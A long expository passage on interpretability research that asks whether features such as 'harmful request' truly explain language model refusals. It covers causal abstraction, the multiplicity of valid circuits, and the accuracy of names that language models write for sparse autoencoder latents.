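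The tracing method works only on some prompts, and the researchers published cases where it succeeded. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so newer models may be organised differently.

### When "harmful request" is one cause

"The request was harmful" comes close to naming a single cause when a model gives a safety refusal rather than an answer. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics are nearly the same, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific harms feed into more general features before the model refuses. The main doubt is about very different harms, such as weapons and fraud in the informal Llama experiment. A developer who relies on this explanation for such harms would do well to test it on each of them.

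Harmfulness also explains why a model gave a safety refusal rather than saying that it didn't know. The refusal direction can't explain this, since the two kinds of reply share most of it. The part specific to safety refusals distinguishes them.

A full explanation of why a model declines requests has to list several causes, as it does for the toy assistant. The request may be harmful, unanswerable, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. These causes may share a late stage that produces the refusal, but calling that stage a "harmful request" feature would be wrong, because it would also be active when a user had merely forgotten an attachment.

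The reason a safety refusal takes one form rather than another also depends on the kind of request, so explaining it requires splitting "harmful request" into a list of specific kinds. For example, steering along the direction for unqualified advice can make a model add that it isn't a lawyer.

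## Whether a formal test can pick the level of detail

Researchers chose most of the categories in these comparisons by judgement, and different choices could have led to different conclusions about whether refusals share a cause. Two methods could replace some of that judgement with a calculation. Causal feature learning builds a coarse cause by grouping detailed ones that have the same effect. Causal abstraction checks a proposed simple model against the network. Both can show that a description is wrong, but it is much less clear that either can determine how detailed the right one should be.

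### Grouping causes by their effects

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) introduced the first method as a way to find which property of an image causes a behaviour, starting from the individual pixels. The researcher fixes the effect and lists the detailed states that the cause can be in. For each state x, the researcher then works out how probable the effect would be if someone brought x about, written do(x). Two states belong to the same group if these probabilities are equal for every value of the effect:

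P(effect | do(x₁)) = P(effect | do(x₂))

For Sophie the pigeon, the states could be all the hues on a colour wheel. She pecks at every red hue with probability 1 and at every other hue with probability 0, so the method sorts the hues into two groups, red and not red, without being given those categories.

The probabilities have to come from interventions because observed frequencies can mislead. If requests about weapons tend to contain technical vocabulary, a model that refuses weapons requests will also refuse technical requests unusually often, even if the vocabulary has no effect. The 2014 method separates the cause from properties that accompany it.

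The groups closely match the idea of proportionality. Each group contains all the states with a given effect, which rules out "scarlet", and no other states, which rules out "coloured". *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) derives the same groups with a method that balances the simplicity of a cause against the control it gives over the effect. The method produces these groups when it gives all the weight to control and the researcher allows exactly as many groups as there are different effects.

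### Why the groups need a threshold

The method works neatly on the toy assistant because it always treats requests of the same kind in the same way. Suppose instead that it declines each kind of request with the probability shown here. The last three columns show the groups that result from different spreads, where the spread is the largest difference allowed between two probabilities in one group.

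| Kind of request | Probability of declining | Exact equality | Spread up to 0.1 | Spread up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.98 | 1 | A | A |
| Fraud | 0.97 | 2 | A | A |
| Harassment | 0.95 | 3 | A | A |
| Self-harm | 0.90 | 4 | A | A |
| Unknowable facts | 0.70 | 5 | B | A |
| Missing attachment | 0.60 | 6 | B | A |
| A recipe | 0.02 | 7 | C | B |
| A translation | 0.01 | 8 | C | B |

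Requiring exact equality leaves eight groups and simplifies nothing. Allowing a spread of 0.1 gives three groups: harmful requests, requests the assistant cannot fulfil, and ordinary requests. Allowing a spread of 0.4 gives two, "something was wrong with the request" and "ordinary". The assistant is the same in all three columns, so the tolerance alone determines the explanation.

Exact equality isn't a realistic standard. In 100 requests of each kind, the assistant would decline about 98 weapons requests and 97 fraud requests, but both counts would vary by one or two from sample to sample. If the test allows some spread between rates, there may be more than one way to group the requests. With a spread of 0.05, harassment (0.95) can join either weapons and fraud or self-harm, but all four are too far apart to form one group.

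One could look for a grouping that holds across many tolerances. The smallest possible number of groups is three for any allowed spread from 0.1 to just under 0.38, and two from there to just under 0.97. This is a reason to distrust a description with five or six groups, but the choice between three and two still depends on how much difference matters to the person asking.

There may also be no useful grouping to find. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) acknowledges that the grouped causes can be "barely coarser (if at all)" than the original ones, and relies on the fact that scientists often find helpful coarse descriptions. The method also can't fix a starting list that is too coarse. If "weapons" covers both bomb-making instructions and questions about museum cannons, the 0.98 figure is an average over dissimilar requests, and no grouping of the eight kinds will separate them.

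Causal feature learning, when applied to requests and replies, doesn't use information about what happens inside the model between them, so it can't distinguish one shared harm feature from four separate detectors.

### Checking a simple model against a network

Causal abstraction compares what happens between input and output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, carries out a particular algorithm.

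A formal test requires two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The low-level model is the network, with a variable for each internal number. The high-level model is the proposed explanation and has only a few variables. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, most simply by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

They also need two maps. The first, τ, translates a state of the network into a state of the simple model. The second, ω, translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

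τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the simple model under ω(i)

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the intervention first and run the simple model. The explanation passes if both methods always give the same result. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, describe this requirement as the fundamental rule of abstraction, but they see no consensus on which of its several versions suits which situation.

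Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task from psychology. A person sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, but no if one of the diamonds is replaced by a square. A simple circuit of equality gates does this with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

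Their network has 13 variables: four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

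y = max(0, max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The value of y is 0 when the pairs are alike and 0.01 when they aren't. The translation from network to circuit sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ equals h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ equals h₄, and C to 1 if y is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit. The following runs all use the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, where only the second pair matches.

| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer, translated | Circuit's answer |
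|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| B₁ set to 1, by setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Alike | Alike |
| B₁ set to 1, by setting h₁ and h₂ to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | Not alike | Alike |

In the second row, the intervention makes the network respond as if the first pair had matched, as the circuit predicts. In the third row, the network and the circuit disagree, but no input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. In this version of causal abstraction, the maps cover only states that the network reaches, so the third row doesn't count against the circuit. Steering with unnaturally large directions raised the same question of whether to count such states.

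Trained networks are harder to match to a simple model. In earlier work on a network that had learned the equality task, Geiger and others found no way to match groups of units to the gates directly. They did find a match after rotating the space of a hidden layer, so that the variables were directions in that space instead of single units. A harmfulness direction is a variable of this kind. A researcher could propose the simple model "request → harmful or not → refuse or answer", copy the value along that direction from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, and check whether the reply changes as the simple model predicts. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

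### Why many explanations pass

Passing the test doesn't determine the level of detail, because very coarse and very fine models pass too. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that any network can be described by a causal model with a single hidden variable equal to the network's output. At the other extreme, a full description of the network is trivially an abstraction of itself. For the equality network, "these inputs give this output", the circuit and the list of 13 variables all pass. The researcher therefore has to choose the variables before the test is of any use.

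Sun and Toneva measure how coarse an explanation is by how much the networks that fit it can differ. They also test whether two networks share an explanation without first stating what it is. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. A score based on the similarity of the networks' activations averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore picked up both the broad difference in method and the finer differences between programs, so the researcher still has to decide whether "it sorts the list" is enough of an explanation.

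One system can also fit different variables at the same level of detail. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, in which D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. This circuit never compares the second pair on its own. But a new variable defined as 1 when D₁ equals D₂, and 0 otherwise, always has the value that B₂ would have had. With this relabelling, the second circuit passes as an implementation of the first. The interventions become strange, however, because setting B₁ to 1 now means fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewiring D₂ to depend only on the last two inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the system a high-level variable is represented.

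Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass a formal test in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". They found 85 parts that gave the right outputs when run alone, and on average 535.8 ways to read the units in each part as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

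As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of fitting places rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one fitting place, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers but did not remove the problem. These networks are tiny and the explanations are all made of logic gates, so the figures are weak evidence about language models. But the competing explanations had similar amounts of detail, so the tests failed to single out an explanation even after the researchers had chosen the level of detail.

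Later work found related problems in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different parts of a model can carry out the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, across three model families, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis led to different circuits that were not interchangeable in function.

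Experiments can still give evidence against a level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons change from one input to the next within a task. It concluded that large-component circuits are too coarse to isolate how a model does a task, and single-neuron circuits are too fine to describe the task in general.

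In the most general result, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The network has to give the right outputs, be large enough to hold the algorithm and lose almost no information between layers. Roughly, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself. For example, if a network's activations contained the full wording of a request, a flexible map could extract a variable called "harmful" from them even if the network never computed whether the request was harmful.

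Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations and directions. This assumes that networks store information linearly, which can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store symbols non-linearly, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma, because without the linear restriction there is no principled way to balance the complexity of a map against its accuracy. Some of the complicated maps were very hard to learn in practice, but passing the test becomes weaker evidence as search methods become more powerful.

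### Stricter tests

Some of the surplus explanations pass only because the tests are weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit leaves every output unchanged, so an explanation can cite A alone or B alone, and preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between them. Interventions on single units rule out both. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the explanation that cites only A predicts 0. The explanation that cites only B fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 0, so only the explanation that cites both units passes.

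In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. They built ten simulated systems whose high-level descriptions experts already accept, such as gas particles, described by the gas laws, and predators and prey, described by the standard equations for their population sizes. They also made broken descriptions of each system. A good score should be close to zero for the accepted description and clearly higher for a broken one.

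Scores that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states did not separate the two reliably. Scores based on interventions did best, but their results differed. The clearest evidence comes from six descriptions that the researchers broke in subtle ways. The table shows which of these descriptions were detected by each of three intervention-based scores. Interchange accuracy, common in research on neural networks, is the share of interchange interventions that change the output as predicted. The causal abstraction error averages the disagreement between the two routes over many interventions, and its full version also scrambles the parts that the explanation leaves out.

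| What is wrong with the description | Interchange accuracy | Causal abstraction error, left-out parts untouched | Causal abstraction error, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Leaves out a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Gets a middle step wrong, with a later error that cancels it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
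| Treats a side effect as a step towards the output | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is wrong only about states that the system never reaches | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Treats a real step as a side effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The third case shows why checking only the output isn't enough. The system doubles its input and adds 3. The broken description triples the input, then multiplies by two thirds and adds 3. Copying the middle value from another run has the same effect on the output in both, so interchange accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

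The first two cases matter most for single-feature explanations, which leave out nearly everything in the network. Someone who explains refusals with a harmfulness direction claims that the rest of the activations make no difference to whether the model refuses, and the full score tests that claim.

About 30 interventions exposed most of the broken descriptions, but rarer errors took proportionally more. If an explanation of refusals were wrong for one request in a thousand, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of finding an exception.

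The benchmark is limited evidence because the people who built it also designed the winning score, and because most of the ten systems have no left-out parts, so the extra check had no effect on them. It is also debatable whether a score should penalise an explanation that is wrong only about states the system never reaches, since such errors would not matter to someone explaining the system's normal behaviour.

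The full score doesn't determine the level of detail either. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, and they leave open which of the valid descriptions are good explanations. Their benchmark includes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, with two accepted descriptions, one in terms of logic gates and the other in terms of the instructions the chip carries out. Both descriptions are correct, so both should pass.

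### Letting new cases decide

Geiger and colleagues accept that very many explanations pass the formal test, and argue that we should judge those explanations by how well they predict the system's behaviour. If we wanted to explain only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time, it would be hard to ask for more than a causal abstraction. But we usually want to know what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and often the task has no exact boundary.

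Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, the circuit of equality gates was the wrong explanation of their success, even if it fitted the first test. Contrived maps should do badly on such tests, because they are fitted to known cases and have little to do with how the system handles new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence for this from language models. Variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would still correctly judge whether a price lay between two numbers when the currency changed.

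The same approach can decide whether harmfulness or the list of four harms better explains the toy assistant's safety refusals. Both explanations pass every test on its eight kinds of request, and only a new kind of harm, such as poaching, can tell them apart. So new cases can support either the coarser explanation or the finer one, which the consistency condition alone could not do.

The result depends on which new cases the researcher tries. An explanation might predict refusals of new kinds of harm very well but fail on familiar harms in another language. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task, so they don't offer a single rule.

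Some explanations may also agree on every new case. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions. They suggest that having several valid explanations may not be a problem for someone who needs only prediction or control. An auditor who wants to know which requests the assistant will refuse could use any of them. The choice matters more to a developer who wants to repair a faulty detector, because two explanations that predict the same replies can locate the detector in different parts of the network.

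## Whether a feature's name says what the feature does

Even when experiments have shown which part of a network produces a behaviour, people describe that part with a word or short phrase, such as "harmful request". The phrase may be narrower or broader than what the feature responds to. "Harmful request" was too broad for the toy assistant's latent for weapons and fraud.

### Precision and recall

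In a 2024 blog post on naming latents, the research group EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier. Someone who knows only the description has to predict which texts activate the latent, and two figures measure how well they can do it:

precision = texts that fit the description and activate the latent ÷ all texts that fit the description

recall = texts that fit the description and activate the latent ÷ all texts that activate the latent

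Suppose the toy assistant receives 800 requests, 100 of each kind, and the latent is active on all 200 weapons and fraud requests and no others.

| Name for the latent | Requests that fit the name | Of these, requests that activate the latent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Weapons or fraud request | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request | 400 | 200 | 50% | 100% |
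| Something wrong with the request | 600 | 200 | 33% | 100% |

As a prediction of when a latent fires, a name that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The terms swap if the latent is treated as a detector of what its name describes. For example, a latent named "harmful requests" that fires on only half of them has 50% recall as a detector.

Both figures depend on the texts in the sample. If the 800 requests had included no harassment or self-harm, "harmful request" would have had perfect precision.

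### Names that the researcher chooses first

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers usually started with the name and then looked for something in the network to match it. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in 2018. The researcher collects examples of a concept and examples without it, records the network's activations on both at some layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's coefficients give a direction for the concept. The researcher then checks, for each input, whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra":

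TCAV score = inputs for which the step raises the class score ÷ all inputs

The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs for which a step along the direction raises the class score, regardless of the size of the change. If the step raised the class score very slightly for three inputs and lowered it a great deal for a fourth, the TCAV score would be 0.75.

The direction can also represent more than its name suggests. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, studied an image classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. Among people without arched eyebrows whom it labelled unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, the highest of any concept they tried. They then used an image generator to give the same people arched eyebrows and change nothing else. This changed the label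 for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men. Removing arched eyebrows from men who had them changed the label for 21.4%.

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction picked up other attributes that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. Makeup is a plausible one, since their causal model links it to eyebrow shape. The comparison isn't exact, because a step can raise the score without changing the classification, and the generated images are imperfect. But the subtraction that produces a "harmfulness" direction also risks picking up attributes that tend to accompany harmfulness.

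TCAV also tests one concept at a time, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the list of concepts has left out something important. In 2020 researchers proposed completeness scores for this purpose. They ask how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

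Suppose the task is to predict which of its three replies the toy assistant will give. Always guessing "safety refusal" is right half of the time. Knowing only whether a request is harmful raises this to 75%, so the completeness is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Knowing only whether something was wrong with the request gives the same accuracy and the same completeness. Knowing either which of the three groups or which of the eight kinds the request belongs to gives a completeness of 1.

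The score therefore shows when a vocabulary is too small, but in this example it doesn't separate "harmful" from "something wrong", and it doesn't penalize needless detail. It can also be too high if a powerful learned function does the recovering, for the same reason that complicated maps make a network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

Methods with completeness guarantees often find their concepts without labelled examples, for instance by clustering activations, so someone has to name the clusters afterwards. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, object that unsupervised methods rely on patterns in the data happening to match the categories experts use. If the patterns don't match, even a complete set of concepts may have no good names.

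### How the vocabulary divides up an effect

The choice of names also affects how important each named concept seems. Bjøru and colleagues show this with a second classifier, which classifies faces as young or not. Age affects the picture partly through grey hair and glasses, and partly through other signs such as wrinkles. If "young" is the only concept in the vocabulary, all of its influence on the classifier's output counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses to the vocabulary makes some of that influence indirect, and adding every visible feature makes all of it indirect.

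Suppose that making a face look old raises the probability that a model classifies it as "old" by 0.90. Grey hair contributes 0.30 of this increase and glasses contribute 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the contributions are assumed to add up.

| Concepts in the vocabulary | Direct effect of age | Effect through other named concepts | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
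| Young, grey hair, glasses | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Young and all visible features | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Bjøru and colleagues conclude that the total effect, unlike the direct effect, is a reliable measure at any level of detail.

In one of their experiments, they took a photograph of a woman classified as young and changed her age in the picture without changing her hair or adding glasses. The classification stayed the same, but it changed if they also added grey hair or glasses, which sometimes come with age. When they included these effects of age, the probability that the classifier would have classified her as old was 12.1%, whereas a method that treated the three concepts as unrelated gave zero. Across all the photographs the difference was tiny (97.2% against 96.6%), so the mistake matters mainly for explanations of single cases, which are what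 people ask for when a model has refused their request.

A concept's direct effect on refusals also depends on which other concepts the researcher includes. If "harmful request" is the only concept, it has a large direct effect on whether the model refuses. Once the researcher adds the model's representation of harm and its refusal feature, the request's harmfulness may have no direct effect, because it works through them. Reporting that "harmfulness has no direct effect on refusals" would then be true but very misleading. A researcher who offers a single name as the reason should give its total effect.

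The total stays constant only if the name refers to the same change each time. Bjøru and colleagues warn that if two attributes usually occur together and only one is in the vocabulary, an image generator may learn to change both under that one name. A researcher who rewrites harmful requests as harmless ones can make the same mistake by also making them shorter or more polite. Bjøru and colleagues also advise against choosing concepts because they ought to guide the model, since this could hide what does guide it.

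### Names that a language model writes

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, far too many for people to name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A program runs a large body of text through the model and collects passages that activate a latent. A language model reads some of them and writes a short description. A second language model then uses the description to try to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that describing 1.5 million latents this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

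The descriptions tend to be too broad, partly because the test rarely gives broad descriptions a lower score. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 100 of 100,000 sentences contain "stop", and in 20 of them it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" then has a precision of only 20%. In EleutherAI's test, the second model compares activating passages with 20 random passages that don't activate the latent. The chance that any of the 20 contains "stop" is under 2%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

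In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replaced the random passages with sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the latent inactive. In the example, the broad description would fail on nearly all such sentences, such as "the bus stop is closed". The stricter test revealed biases in existing methods. They also had the language model write descriptions in separate components, because one latent can respond to several unrelated things, and refine them step by step with a tree search over candidates. Both changes improved the descriptions.

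Recent papers still find features whose descriptions are too broad or wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked descriptions of latents against text patterns that a program can match exactly. About half of the descriptions were near-perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead wrote new texts from each description and tested whether they activated the latent. Texts written to fit one latent's published label, "web development instructions", did not activate it. That latent responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose these two cases to showcase their own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

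Studying examples more closely doesn't always produce a better name. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on a latent's strongest examples were too narrow, because they missed what the latent does at lower levels of activity. Asking the language model that writes the descriptions to reason step by step made them vaguer. According to *DECODE* (2026), different language models may give the same latent contradictory names, and nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model test and revise several descriptions in turn. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no examples and instead trains a language model to put a latent's direction into words.

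### One name for many latents

An accurate description of one latent can also fit others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. They had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 latents in 18 layers of two models. On average, someone who knew a latent's label would still have had about seven latents to choose from.

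McCann concludes that "the model uses a plural-nouns feature" should be read as "the model uses one of the 101 latents with this label". This distinction matters more to a developer who needs to know which part to change than to someone who wants a reason for the model's behaviour, because a hundred latents in different layers may all represent the same property. But according to Marks and colleagues' notes, some of the 101 respond mainly to plurals in algebra or scientific writing, so the label was too broad for those.

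McCann proposes testing a name against the latent's closest neighbours. One text activates the latent but not its neighbour, another does the reverse, and a language model must use the name to tell which is which. A name that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, no better than chance. McCann has not yet run this test on real descriptions.

### Names for what activates a latent and names for what it does

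Nearly all of these methods name a latent after the texts that activate it, so the name may give no information about the latent's effect on the output. EleutherAI ran its procedure on the latents behind Marks and colleagues' classifier of professors and nurses. One latent was active on function words and punctuation, with no pattern that a reader could find, but it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely. "Promotes female pronouns" is a good name for this latent, but it would score poorly on a test of how well the name predicts which passages activate the latent.

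McCann cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, which similarly found that a description can predict a latent's activity well without predicting what happens when researchers intervene on it. For a "harmful request" feature to explain a refusal, the name must correctly describe when the feature is active, and the feature must make the model refuse.

### Measuring how fine a concept is

In 2026 several groups began to treat a concept's level of detail as a criterion for judging explanations, though they measure different things.

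Schnake and colleagues treat level of detail as part of a requirement they call sufficiency. A vocabulary should be fine enough to isolate the evidence that a model uses, and wide enough to cover all of it. They rate existing methods on both points, using their own judgement. They rate TCAV as fine enough but not wide enough, because it can test only the concepts that somebody thought of. One of their experiments measures granularity more directly. They added a mark to every picture of a handwritten 6, so that a classifier could learn to recognise the mark instead of the digit. They then removed the parts of the training pictures that matched the mark, using either single pixels or the items of a learned dictionary, and retrained the classifier. The best vocabulary in this test is the one that lets a researcher remove the mark and little else. With the dictionary, removing 1.0% to 5.8% of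 the items gave the best accuracy, within 0.7 percentage points of a classifier trained on clean pictures. With pixels, they had to remove 5.7% to 9.6%.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures a concept's granularity inside the network by calculating its direction separately for different inputs and scoring how much, and in what pattern, the directions vary. Across 20 concepts, those with higher granularity tended to respond less well to steering along a single direction (a rank correlation of −0.46). When the direction changes between inputs, no single direction can match them all. In the informal Llama experiment, for example, the weapons and fraud directions had a similarity of only 0.35. The direction midway between them has a similarity of about 0.82 with each, so steering along it under the name "harmful" would match neither exactly. A high granularity score could therefore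 be a sign that one name covers several things.

Other measures concern the wording. *Granuscore* (2026) scores how fine-grained a text is, separately from how much information it gives. "Poodle" is finer than "dog", whereas "the dog that barked last night" says more about a dog without using a finer category. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify pictures and explain their answers, and had another model rate the explanations from 1 to 5. One rating was for specific detail and another for whether the explanation identified what distinguishes the chosen class from the others. Explanations that identified this tended to accompany correct answers, but requiring more formal explanations lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 90.1%. The ratings compare the explanation with the picture, so a very specific explanation could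 score well and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

### A strict test of the name "reasoning"

Many researchers have reported latents that represent reasoning, usually after finding that these latents are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three conditions that a latent must meet to count as a reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, it must not respond to other text that contains typical reasoning phrases such as "let us consider", and it must stay active when the wording of the reasoning changes but its logic stays the same.

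They took the 100 most promising latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the latents significantly more active. Some of these effects were small, but in many combinations more than a third of the latents responded strongly. For 248 of the latents that had not responded, a language model then guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples. One counterexample was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the chatty style of a model thinking aloud. All 248 failed, because each was active on some text without reasoning and inactive on some reworded reasoning.

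Misleading feature names may be partly due to how sparse autoencoders work. Reasoning takes many forms, but a word such as "wait" recurs in most of them. Ma and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the sparsity penalty keeps the recurring cue and suppresses most of the variation. Harmful requests are also varied, and many contain alarming words, so a "harmful request" latent could easily just detect those words.

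However, the test is strict. It allows up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each type, so a latent that fits its name 95% of the time might well fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model could represent reasoning across many latents, in which case no single latent would pass.

### When "harmful request" can be the reason for a refusal

A similar test for "harmful request" should measure how often the name fails on requests the researcher did not use to find the feature.

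| What the researcher does | What the feature should do if the name is right | If it doesn't, a better name may be |
|---|---|---|
| Collects harmful requests of many kinds, including new ones such as poaching | Be active on nearly all of them | The kinds that activate it, such as "weapons or fraud" |
| Writes harmless requests with the same topics and words, such as how to kill a stalled process | Be inactive on nearly all of them | "Violent wording" |
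| Rewords or translates harmful requests and removes the alarming words | Stay active | The words or language it depends on |
| Lowers the feature to its usual value on harmless requests | Make the model answer, and also judge the request less harmful if asked | "Refusal", if only the reply changes |

The first three rows check when the feature is active, and the last checks what it does. Zhao and colleagues used the question in the last row to separate harmfulness from refusal.

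A few failures in the second row need not rule out the name, since a feature that represents harm can sometimes misrepresent a harmless request as harmful. Precision and recall can help the researcher decide whether such cases are mistakes or a sign that the feature represents something else. Suppose a feature is active on 95 of 100 harmful requests and on no harmless requests with ordinary wording, and the sample also contains 50 harmless requests with violent words.

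| Harmless requests with violent words that activate the feature | "Harmful request": precision, recall | "Harmful or violently worded request": precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 95%, 90% | 70%, 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 95%, 68% | 93%, 100% |

In the first row, "harmful request" is the better name, and it makes sense to call the ten exceptions mistakes. In the second row, the broader name fits much better, so it would be wrong to tell a user that the model refused because it classified the request as harmful, even if the feature did cause the refusal.

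A good name for a feature doesn't show that the feature explains a particular refusal. To show that, the researcher has to check that the feature was active on the request, then lower its activation to the value it has on a closely matched harmless request. If the model then answers, "the model represented the request as harmful" is a well-supported reason for the refusal. If the model still refuses, either the feature played no part or something else was also enough to cause it to refuse.
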